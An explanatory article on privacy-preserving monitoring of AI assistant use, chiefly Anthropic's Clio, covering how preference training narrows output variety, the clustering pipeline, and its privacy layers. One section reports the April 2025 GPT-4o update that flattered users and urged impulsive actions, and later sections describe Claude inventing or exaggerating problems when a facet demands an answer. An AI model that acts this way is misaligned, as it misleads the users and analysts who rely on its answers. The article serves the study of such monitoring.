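# Privacy-preserving monitoring of AI assistant use to detect population-wide effects

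## Why comparing single responses can miss effects on a population

In privacy-preserving monitoring of AI assistants, software analyzes large numbers of conversations and shows human analysts patterns across many users, but not the conversations themselves. AI companies use it after releasing an assistant to find out how people use it and what effects that use has. The first widely documented system was Clio, which the AI company Anthropic described in December 2024 and was calling Anthropic Insights by August 2026.

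One reason to build such tools is that an assistant can have population-level effects, which are changes in a whole group of users that need not be visible in any one conversation. For example, a thousand job applicants may each get a good cover letter from an assistant, but the letters may all be very similar. This would be homogenization, a fall in the variety of what different people write, think or choose. Single conversations may also not reveal cumulative influence, a change in a person's beliefs, values or habits that builds up over many conversations. Developers already train assistants on a large record of which answers people like, but that record consists mostly of judgments on single responses, so it may miss both effects.

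### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI responses a person or model judged better. A typical record holds a prompt, two responses and the judge's choice. Nobody can judge every response an assistant might write, so developers use the records to train a reward model, which scores any response, and the scores then guide the assistant's training. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

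P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains.

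Training then pushes the assistant toward high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This trade-off has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Setting the derivative of "score minus penalty" to zero gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

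π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y and π(y) is the trained model's. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by an exponential of its score. When β is small, the exponential is steep.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now train on synthetic data they generate from written specifications as well as on human comparisons, though human feedback still plays a central part.

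### Nearly every café gets the same name

In an invented example, people opening cafés ask an assistant for a name, and it suggests A half the time and B the other half. Raters who compare the two names mildly prefer A, by 60 to 40. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the developer then trains the assistant with β = 0.1, the odds of A against B rise from even to exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The assistant then suggests A about 98% of the time.

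The chance that two café owners get different names has dropped from 50% to about 3%, although nobody made a mistake. The raters recorded every comparison correctly, the reward model reproduces the 60–40 split exactly, and the training found the optimum of its objective. A side-by-side test would even favor the new assistant over the old one, because raters pick the new assistant's name about 60% of the time when the two propose different names.

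In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved the general result that if a share p of raters prefers a response, the optimal trained model gives it with probability proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β). Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, if two responses start out equally likely, an 80–20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% for the preferred one. Training can stop short of the optimum, so a given product's responses may be less skewed than this.

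This can happen even when raters don't disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred responses to open-ended requests, where such datasets commonly have about three. Scores from six leading reward models tracked these ratings noticeably worse when people found the responses about equally good, and also when people disagreed. So a reward model may score two answers differently even though people like them equally. At β = 0.1, a spurious gap of 0.2, equivalent to a 55–45 vote, is enough to send one of the two answers to 88% of users.

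The 60–40 record is also ambiguous. It could mean that six raters in ten firmly prefer A and four firmly prefer B, or that every rater wavers and picks A six times in ten. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites earlier proofs that infinitely many mixtures of individual tastes can produce the same choice frequencies. If preferences are firm, the trained assistant gives four café owners in ten a name they like less. If they waver, hardly any individual owner loses anything, and the loss appears only when people encounter many cafés with the same name.

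That loss does not appear in the data, because a reward r is calculated from one prompt and one response, while variety is a property of a collection. How good a café name is depends partly on how many other cafés use it, which a rater comparing two names cannot know. Economists call such an effect on people outside the choice an externality. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models one for writing style. In the model, each author decides how far to conform to the style of a shared assistant, weighing clarity and fluency against distinctiveness. Authors who choose rationally for themselves can conform more than is best for the group, because they do not consider the value of their own distinctiveness to others. Diversity is measured as the average divergence between pairs of authors, so it is undefined for a single author.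 The work is theoretical, with synthetic simulations, and concerns style rather than ideas. Thejaswi and colleagues also grant that some convergence is useful, because shared conventions make text easier to read. A measured fall in variety is therefore not automatically a harm.

Preference training is only one cause of the narrowing in real models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version that reasons step by step lost 62% of the original diversity during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and only 4 more percentage points during preference training. Its examples came from two teacher models. The version that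 answers directly, whose examples came from a wider mix of sources, was 38% less diverse than the original after fine-tuning and lost another 23 points during preference training. The café calculation therefore isolates one cause, and often not the largest. Raters who compare two answers at a time would not report a loss of variety from either stage.

### Traits that both responses share

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both changes none of its predicted choices. Suppose that both café names are puns on "bean", and that raters are tired of such puns. If each score is the name's own merit plus a term w for being a bean pun, then w appears in both r(A) and r(B) and cancels. More raters or more comparisons of the same kind would not help. Raters' choices cannot show their dislike of a trait that never differs within a pair, so the trained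 assistant keeps that trait from the starting model.

Such pairs may be common, because language models often produce the same idea first. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. If a developer drew pairs at random from those answers, both would use the river in about 65% of pairs, and only about 31% would offer a rater a choice between an answer with a river and one without. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this is close to a worst case. Matching pairs could be even more common if both answers came from a single model that had already lost much of its variety in fine-tuning.

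The starting model's habits also survive when pairs do vary. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form "preference collapse", in which a response that the starting model never gives stays at zero, whatever the raters think of it. The effect is almost as strong for responses the starting model rarely gives. If the starting assistant answers A 99% of the time and raters prefer B by 60 to 40, then with β = 1 the penalty for departing from the starting model is strong enough that the trained assistant still answers A 98.5% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the penalty and brings A down to 63%, but the same setting exaggerates the raters' preference and turned an even start into a near-monopoly.

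### Effects that appear after the rating

Raters judge a response when it arrives or at the end of a conversation. As Sharma and colleagues note, most preference datasets therefore capture short-term preferences, and what people prefer in the moment can differ from what serves them over a year. They argue that small effects compound, because someone who acts on a slightly distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion and makes the next decision from there. They could not measure this compounding because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. They did find that users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than the baseline, so ratings do not necessarily penalize such conversations.

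In one well-documented case, short-term approval misled a developer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the shift. Automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable evaluation and trial results and released the update. It recognized the problem from early usage and user feedback within about two days of full release, and began to withdraw the update. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to focusing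 too much on short-term feedback and not accounting enough for how people's interactions evolve over time.

The episode is good evidence that ratings and trials can miss a problem that becomes apparent when many people use a model. It is weaker evidence about slow influence, because flattery is visible in a single reply to anyone who looks for it, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before release. A drift in users' opinions over six months would not have been noticeable within a weekend.

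### Redesigning the ratings

One objection is that this argument covers only one way of collecting and using preferences, and developers could choose another. They could preserve the split among raters instead of amplifying the majority, reward sets of responses for being varied, or ask for ratings later. Researchers have tried each of these, with some good results.

To keep the split, Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, separates the KL penalty into two parts. One keeps the assistant's answers likely under the starting model, and the other, which gets its own weight, α, keeps them varied. The café assistant would answer A 60% of the time with α = 1, matching the raters, and 88% of the time with α at twice β, a setting the researchers illustrate. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method increased variety with less loss of quality than the usual approach of sampling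 more randomly. It worked best at intermediate settings, however, and quality began to fall as α rose further. The researchers suggest that noise is one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset, and if much of that disagreement was random error, favoring the majority somewhat helps filter it out.

Other proposals replace the single score with multiple rewards. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses an ensemble of reward functions, built so that the share of them ranking A above B matches the share of people who do. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a separate reward for each user, arguing that a shared reward merges different tastes into a generic one. Either could keep name B available to the owners who like it, but neither helps with a trait that didn't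 vary between the compared responses.

Rewarding whole sets of responses has produced the most striking results. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight responses to each training prompt. A classifier grouped the responses by meaning, and each response earned its quality score multiplied by the share of the others that differed from it in meaning. On a benchmark of varied answers, an 8-billion-parameter model produced 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before this training, 2.08 after training for quality alone, and 5.49 after training with the combined reward. The combined reward also did better on a standard test of quality, with a win rate of 55.2%, compared with 48.7% for quality alone. One of their examples is similar to the café example. When asked four times for a single shop to try first for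 a leather wallet, the original 70-billion-parameter model answered Amazon every time. After the training, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

This nearly solves the problem when many owners type the same request, since variety across eight samples becomes variety across eight cafés. But it covers only one prompt at a time. Owners of bakeries, tea rooms and juice bars send different requests, and if all of them get bean puns, no single training group contains the evidence. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) makes a related point that methods that favor unusual responses among the good ones, or record near-equal responses as ties, reduce the pressure toward one answer but operate on a single prompt or comparison.

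Developers can also keep the ratings unchanged and reword the request without the user seeing it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could explain.

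Delaying the rating is harder. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants with simulated hindsight. A simulated customer takes advice and decides whether to buy, a second model generates the outcome, and the rating comes only after that. They compared these assistants with ordinarily trained ones in an experiment with 200 people, who got advice, decided whether to buy, rated the assistant, learned whether the product met their requirement, and then rated the assistant again.

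| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the advice (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The top row is troubling because anyone who had only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. Still, the outcome in this experiment was a fact that a simulator can supply in seconds, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Simulating how two years of advice affect someone's judgment is harder, and Liang and colleagues say that long chains of consequences will need more adaptive methods.

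Companies that recommend films and pictures have worked on the same problem with real users. Netflix wants its recommendations to serve long-term satisfaction, but *GenRec* (2026), which describes the company's ranking model, calls the true long-term metrics noisy and delayed, and instead uses stable proxies learned from past behavior. Pinterest also uses proxies in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which treats a glance of under a second at an enlarged picture as a warning sign. Such proxies could mislead when applied to an assistant, because a user who has become dependent on it comes back every day and looks satisfied by most measures of engagement.

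The objection is partly right, because better preference data can narrow each gap once a designer knows what to look for. But the designer still has to decide which answers a diversity reward should count as different and which simulated outcome matters. Someone then has to learn from actual use which of those decisions were wrong.

### What monitoring would have to observe

When all the compared responses share a trait, comparing them cannot show how common the trait is, so monitoring has to measure its frequency directly. An analyst would count how often the assistant proposes a name with a bean pun across real requests, then compare that rate with the rate in names people chose without the assistant. The choice of reference matters as much as the count. Jiang and colleagues reported that a model's answers to the same prompt usually had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with about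 0.1 for answers to unrelated prompts. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, which is much closer to 0.8. Human writing is also a necessary reference, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a model that does so may only be copying them. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a small pilot, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so text from before assistants became common may turn out to be the best reference left.

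Detecting homogenization requires data on similar requests from many users, and a way to tell those users apart, so that ten people who receive the same café name aren't confused with one person who regenerated the response ten times. Ideally the data would also show whether people used the suggestions, because an owner who reads the assistant's suggestion but names the café after her grandmother has added to the variety of names.

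Cumulative influence requires the most data to detect. An analyst needs to observe the same people at more than one time, along with comparable people who used the assistant less. A rising share of deferential conversations might mean that users are changing or that a different kind of user has arrived, and an analyst cannot tell which from unlinked transcripts. Linking each person's conversations over months would help, but it would also create the kind of personal record that privacy-preserving tools exist to avoid.

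## How conversations become aggregate patterns

Clio turns a large sample of conversations into named groups and simple counts. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, does most of the reading and writing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps and includes most of the prompts, so an invented conversation can show what each step keeps and loses.

Suppose a woman tells Claude that she and her sister Rosa are opening a small café with secondhand books on Mill Street in Ludlow, and asks for a name. Claude suggests five, starting with Bean There. She asks for something less jokey, Claude offers The Quiet Bean, and she says she will ask Rosa.

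### Questions about every conversation

The first step is sampling, which Tamkin and colleagues did in two ways. One was to draw conversations at random, which gives each the same chance of being included. The other was to draw Claude's replies at random and keep one entry per conversation. This favors long conversations, so one with 30 replies is about ten times as likely to be included as the café conversation, which has three. They used the first method to rank the most common uses of Claude and the second to compare languages, so shares from the two analyses do not measure quite the same thing. An analyst can also narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Anthropic did this before the 2024 US election to find conversations about politics and voting.

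Claude then answers a fixed list of questions, called facets, about each sampled conversation. The first four facets in this table are close to ones Tamkin and colleagues used, and the last is invented.

| Facet | Kind of answer | Answer for the café conversation | What the analyst receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the user's overall request? | Open-ended | To suggest names for a small café that sells secondhand books | Clusters of similar requests, with their sizes |
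| What is the main language? | Category | English | The share of each language |
| How concerning is the conversation, from 1 to 5? | Number | 1 | A tally of scores |
| How many messages did the user send? | Number, which a program counts | 3 | A tally of message counts |
| Does any suggested name pun on "bean"? | Yes or no | Yes | The share of "yes" |

Categories and numbers can be counted directly, but open-ended answers are sentences, nearly all of them different, so Clio has to group them before they can be counted.

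For open-ended facets, the prompt instructs Claude to write at most two sentences in English and leave out proper nouns and personal details. This removes Rosa, Mill Street and Ludlow, as intended, but it also removes Bean There. The request facet would not have recorded that name anyway, because it covers what the user wanted, not what Claude answered. An analyst who looked only at requests would see many people naming cafés but could not tell whether they all got the same names.

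The yes-or-no facet would give that count, but only if someone already suspected bean puns. An open-ended facet such as "What idea is the assistant's first suggestion based on?" could reveal a pun nobody was looking for, because Clio would then group conversations by the suggestion instead of the request.

### From sentences to clusters

To group the open-ended answers, Clio converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together, so a request to name a café should be close to a request to name a bakery and far from a request to fix a Python script. The 2024 version used a public model that produces 768 numbers per answer.

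A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the embeddings into k clusters, which are groups of conversations whose embeddings lie close together. It looks for the centers and memberships that minimize the total squared distance between each conversation and the center of its cluster:

minimize Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, cⱼ is the center of cluster j, and pᵢⱼ is 1 if the conversation belongs to that cluster and 0 if not. Every conversation belongs to exactly one cluster. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues, 2025) breaks k-means into three steps. The algorithm places k centers at random, assigns each point to the nearest center, and moves each center to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

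The result can depend on where the centers start. Suppose there are four summaries, which ask for a café name, a bakery name, a café business plan and a bakery business plan, and each embedding has two numbers instead of 768. The first number separates names from plans, which lie 4 apart, and the second separates cafés from bakeries, which lie 2 apart. With k = 2, the best solution groups the two names together and the two plans together, for a total squared distance of 4. But if the centers start on the two names, each plan joins the name for the same kind of business. The centers then move to the middle of the café pair and the middle of the bakery pair. No summary is closer to the other center, so the algorithm stops at a total of 16. This happens for two of the six pairs of summaries on which the centers could start. Running the algorithm from several starts and keeping the result with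 the lowest total helps, but does not guarantee the best answer.

The same conversations can sometimes be grouped in more than one sensible way, and restarting the clustering algorithm doesn't fix this. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) compared repeated runs of a similar method and found stable clusters on all but two datasets. The insurance conversations in one could be grouped by underwriting task or by the type of business seeking insurance, and the programming questions in the other could be grouped by type of question or by programming language.

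The value of k determines how fine-grained the patterns can be. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample but does not publish it, because it would help abusers estimate how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster. *Urania* (2025) uses a simplified copy of Clio, with k set to give about 150 conversations per cluster. At that setting, a request made by only 20 people in the sample would probably fall into a broader cluster.

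### What the analyst sees

Claude then writes a name and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, with instructions to write a name that distinguishes the two groups. The café conversation might end up in a cluster named "Suggest names for cafés and small food businesses".

A large sample can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' names and descriptions, groups them into neighborhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighborhood. Claude then removes duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the category that fits it best, and renames each category to match its contents. Clio repeats this process until the top level has few enough categories. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each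 level, so 1,000 clusters might become 100 and then 10.

After Clio removes small clusters and descriptions with identifying details, the analyst can browse the rest as a tree or as a map that places similar clusters close together. Selecting a cluster shows its size, how its other facets break down, and how those shares have changed over time. Coloring the map by a facet can show, for example, where Spanish is common. An analyst who had included the pun question could see how often "yes" occurred among the conversations about naming food businesses, but could not open the individual conversation about Bean There.

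Summarizing and grouping conversations can remove a lot of detail. In one example that Tamkin and colleagues took from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, a user wanted a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing. Claude summarized the clip as being about digital marketing. Clio then put the conversation in a cluster of social media captions "for diverse topics", then in a broader group about social media content, and finally under digital marketing strategies. These categories are reasonable, but a researcher studying video marketing would not find the conversation through them.

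### How accurate and costly Clio was in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process by running Clio on conversations with known topics. They listed 20 categories, then had Claude generate subcategories and 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

This test was easier than it may appear because Clio received the 20 correct categories in advance. It formed the small clusters without help, then only had to match them to those categories. Claude had also written the conversations to fit the categories, so they were probably tidier than real ones. When Clio also had to create the broad categories, most were sensible, but it put a large share of the questions about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. On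 a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84% when Clio was given the categories. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects.

Staff also checked individual steps by hand. They read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations where the summary left out some requests. A review of 5,904 cluster assignments found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster. These mistakes were often subtle, such as a stock analysis in a cluster about business case studies.

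Anthropic later tested whether clusters can stand in for single conversations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) classified conversations by occupational task, then repeated the analysis with whole clusters. The two analyses gave similar results for many questions, including how much use comes from each broad group of occupations, as long as the clusters were large. Smaller or more scattered patterns are harder to analyze this way. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), which used a different system to cluster sentences, gave a model four sentences from one cluster and one from another and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model was right about 94% of the time when the four came from near the cluster's center, but only 72% to 77% of the time when they were random members. Someone who sees only a cluster's most typical examples can therefore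 think it is more coherent than it is. Clio avoids one form of this mistake by using random members when it names a cluster.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. Of that, $45.00 was for a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, to read the conversations and answer one open-ended facet. A second such facet would have added nearly as much.

The accuracy and cost figures reflect the models and prices of 2024. In *Calliope*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) processed over a million short utterances for about $40, using a method similar to Clio's. An utterance is much shorter than a conversation, so the two prices are not directly comparable, but cost evidently does not limit this kind of monitoring.

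### Abuse that no single conversation reveals

Anthropic used Clio early on to find coordinated abuse. *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that in late September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. Asking for search keywords is ordinary, and none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but Clio had grouped them into a large cluster in which many accounts asked for keywords about the same topic. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them.

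In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. In a third, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues say that several of these attempts would have evaded software that matches strings of text, whereas embeddings group requests with the same meaning even when the wording differs. Anthropic's alignment blog gives another example of harm that appears only in the aggregate. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single click looks the same in both cases.

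These cases are good evidence that clustering can find similar activity across accounts, but weaker evidence about Clio as a research tool, because Anthropic switched off some of its privacy protections for safety work. The minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check did not apply, authorized staff could trace results to accounts, and a few of them could read flagged conversations. It is also unknown how many networks Clio missed. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove that a pattern is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In a later report on misuse, which included a network that ran influence campaigns for paying clients, Anthropic credited Clio together with a second summarizing method and automated classifiers, so it is hard to tell how much Clio contributed.

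The spam accounts' requests, which the request facet records, were also similar. But café owners who receive the same name may have asked for it in quite different ways.

### Answers that the question forces

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) advises outside researchers using Clio on how to read its clusters. Much of the appendix concerns open-ended facets that require a judgment. Claude answers such a question for every conversation, even when the conversation gives no basis for an answer. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a facet covers the user's attitude toward running. Claude might record someone who wants book recommendations as disliking running, on the grounds that reading is a stationary activity.

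The same thing happens when an analyst uses a facet to find out what went wrong. If the facet is the assistant's main mistake and 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a real one, Claude will still name a mistake for all 1,000. Clio will sort these into clusters, and the analyst will see a detailed catalog of failures in which 95% of the entries are trivial or imaginary. Anthropic strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from such facets. It suggests adding an explicit answer for "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the conversations that have a problem.

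Descriptions can also make real but minor issues sound serious. According to Anthropic, legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user may become "uncritical sycophancy". One cause is the prompts, which tell Claude not to hesitate to describe harmful subjects and to slightly prefer cluster names that clearly describe harmful behavior. That wording makes sense for catching spam networks, where staff investigate each lead and a false alarm takes some of their time, but it is poorly suited to research, where the description may be the final result. The other cause is Claude's tendency to name an issue when asked for one. The two causes can compound, because Claude exaggerates first in its answers about single conversations and again when it names the cluster.

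### Clusters are poor measures of frequency

Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. The starting points of k-means vary, and so does Claude's wording. A small change in a summary's wording can move a conversation into a different cluster. Few of the boundaries between clusters are natural, since Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as varying continuously rather than falling into separate types. One run might have a single cluster for naming food businesses, while the next divides the same conversations between "café branding" and "creative naming". The second run would then appear to show a drop in café naming, although nobody's behavior had changed.

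Anthropic also combines some clusters that are too small to show, so a single published cluster may contain unrelated activities. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, but Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics. If the café owner had gone on to ask about her lease, Clio might have counted her conversation under commercial property instead of naming.

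Anthropic recommends using categorical facets to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains. The categories stay the same between runs, although Claude can still put a conversation in the wrong one.

Some researchers prefer to group conversations without embeddings. Cohen and colleagues call Clio's method lossy because it reduces a detailed summary to a fixed list of numbers and then has to work out a description from the resulting group. In their system, Calliope, a model extracts keywords from each conversation, proposes topics from the most frequent keywords, and assigns every conversation to a topic. They compared it with the system from *Urania*, which clusters embeddings under stricter privacy rules than Clio's. Calliope did much better when a judge had to match conversations to the right description, but the two systems did about equally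 well when the judge had to find the odd one out. Calliope's advantage was therefore more in describing groups than in forming them. Relying entirely on a language model can make results less stable, however. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, a model that labeled conversations one at a time, reusing existing labels or adding new ones, produced different groups depending on the order of the data.

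### Checking results that nobody can read

The accuracy figures from 2024 apply to facets about a conversation's topic. Anthropic says that the original tests did not validate facets about Claude's behavior or users' emotions, and that nobody should cite the published figures in support of such clusters. This matters for cumulative influence because a facet that might detect it would record, for example, whether Claude flattered the user or whether the user seemed dependent on Claude.

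The concern score, which runs from 1 to 5, is the closest thing to an exception. On the same 200 conversations, Claude's scores and the staff's had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. That supports using the scores to compare groups of conversations, but it does not show that the scores are correct, because a model that rated everything too high could still put the conversations in the right order.

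Analysts without access to the transcripts can't open ten conversations from a suspicious cluster to check whether its description is fair. They have only the description, which can be just as fluent when it is wrong. Running Clio again helps with random errors, but if the wording of a question leads Claude to the same mistake every time, the second run will repeat it. An odd-one-out test on the summaries can also miss this kind of mistake, because a hundred summaries that wrongly say the user dislikes running would form a coherent cluster.

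Anthropic's own teams revise their questions many times over several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). The outside researchers could not do that, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results for one facet because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the descriptions misleading.

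Tests on synthetic conversations, such as the one that produced the 94% figure, don't require access to anyone's data. But staff could check Claude's summaries of real conversations in 2024 only because Anthropic lets a few employees read such conversations for limited purposes. Using real conversations to validate a facet about flattery or dependence would require the same kind of access, and those conversations would probably be among users' most personal.

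## Protecting users with filters, thresholds and audits

The woman naming a café told Claude her sister's name, her street and her town, and an analyst using Clio should learn none of them. Tamkin and colleagues count any information as private, not just names, if it could identify a person, a small number of people or a specific organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Clio processes the raw conversations in a restricted computing environment, and clusters leave that environment only after passing four layers of protection. Three of the layers depend on Claude's judgment, and the fourth depends on counting.

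### The four layers in order

The first layer is the instruction to leave names and other personal details out of each conversation's summary. The summaries usually omit names but often include other details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran Clio's published prompt on 100 invented conversations about patients. Claude 3 Haiku, the model that wrote Clio's summaries in 2024, included the patient's gender in 53% of the resulting summaries, the disease in 49% and the age in 22%.

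Including the disease in the summary is not clearly an error. A summary of a medical question is of little use without the medical problem, and the prompt's list of things to omit includes phone numbers and locations but not illnesses. But a gender, an age and a rare disease can together identify one person, even though each describes many people.

Clio then applies aggregation thresholds, the minimum numbers of users and conversations a cluster needs before Clio shows it. It counts users as well as conversations because one person may return to the same subject 30 times. The thresholds remove unusual requests, which are often the easiest to trace. They don't hide a group that is large enough to pass but still recognizable, such as the congregation of one church. They also count accounts rather than people, so someone with many accounts, like the spammers Anthropic caught in 2024, can count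 as many users.

Claude then describes each surviving cluster, again with instructions to leave out private information and to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. If only one café in the cluster sells secondhand books, the description should therefore omit the books. However, a detail that most members share will stay, and Claude may repeat an unusual detail by mistake.

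Finally, Claude audits each cluster's name and description by rating them from 1 to 5. Text rated 1 could identify an individual or a small group, and text rated 2 could identify a specific organization or community. A 3 might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, which Tamkin and colleagues consider acceptable, and a 5 means there are no identifying details. In one example from the prompt, similar to the café, a request for help with a named bubble tea shop's website scores 2. Another example describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and scores 5, because the scale measures how identifiable people are, not how sensitive the subject is. The audit is weakest at catching facts that identify someone only in combination, or only to a reader who already knows part of the story.

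Several imperfect layers can protect people well if they fail independently. Suppose each of Claude's three checks missed 10% of private details. If the misses were independent, only 0.1% of the details would pass all three. But the same family of models performs every check, and if the models miss the same kind of detail each time, the combined miss rate could stay near 10%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the failures may be correlated.

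### Why a minimum size is not a guarantee

Clio's thresholds resemble k-anonymity, a privacy standard for tables of personal records. A table is k-anonymous if each row matches at least k − 1 others on every attribute that outsiders could use to recognize someone. Suppose a hospital publishes each patient's age band, gender, postcode and diagnosis, with k = 5. Someone who knows that a neighbor in his forties is in the table will find at least five matching rows and can't tell which is his. Even a k-anonymous table can still reveal private information. If every matching row lists lung cancer, that person learns the neighbor's diagnosis without knowing which row is his.

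Clio offers a weaker guarantee than k-anonymity, which a program can verify by checking that rows of a table match. The members of a Clio cluster are only similar, and nobody can list in advance every phrase in a written description that might identify someone. The description of a 100-person cluster could therefore include a detail that is true of only one person. Tamkin and colleagues say that descriptions this rich make it difficult to apply k-anonymity or differential privacy, which mathematically limits one record's influence on the results. They instead rely on Clio's layers of protection and measure how much private information gets through.

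Published percentages can also reveal a group that was withheld for being too small. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations where the published figures are 70% low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must have been high frustration. Anthropic does not consider this harmful in itself, because knowing that one unnamed person was very frustrated does not reveal who it was.

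*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a threshold and a filter in a much simpler system than Clio. Mehta generated 3,000 short conversations, planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in many of them, and grouped the conversations with k-means. When the cluster descriptions quoted sample messages, planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and automatically deleted text that looked like contact details or planted strings. No planted strings appeared in the remaining descriptions, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

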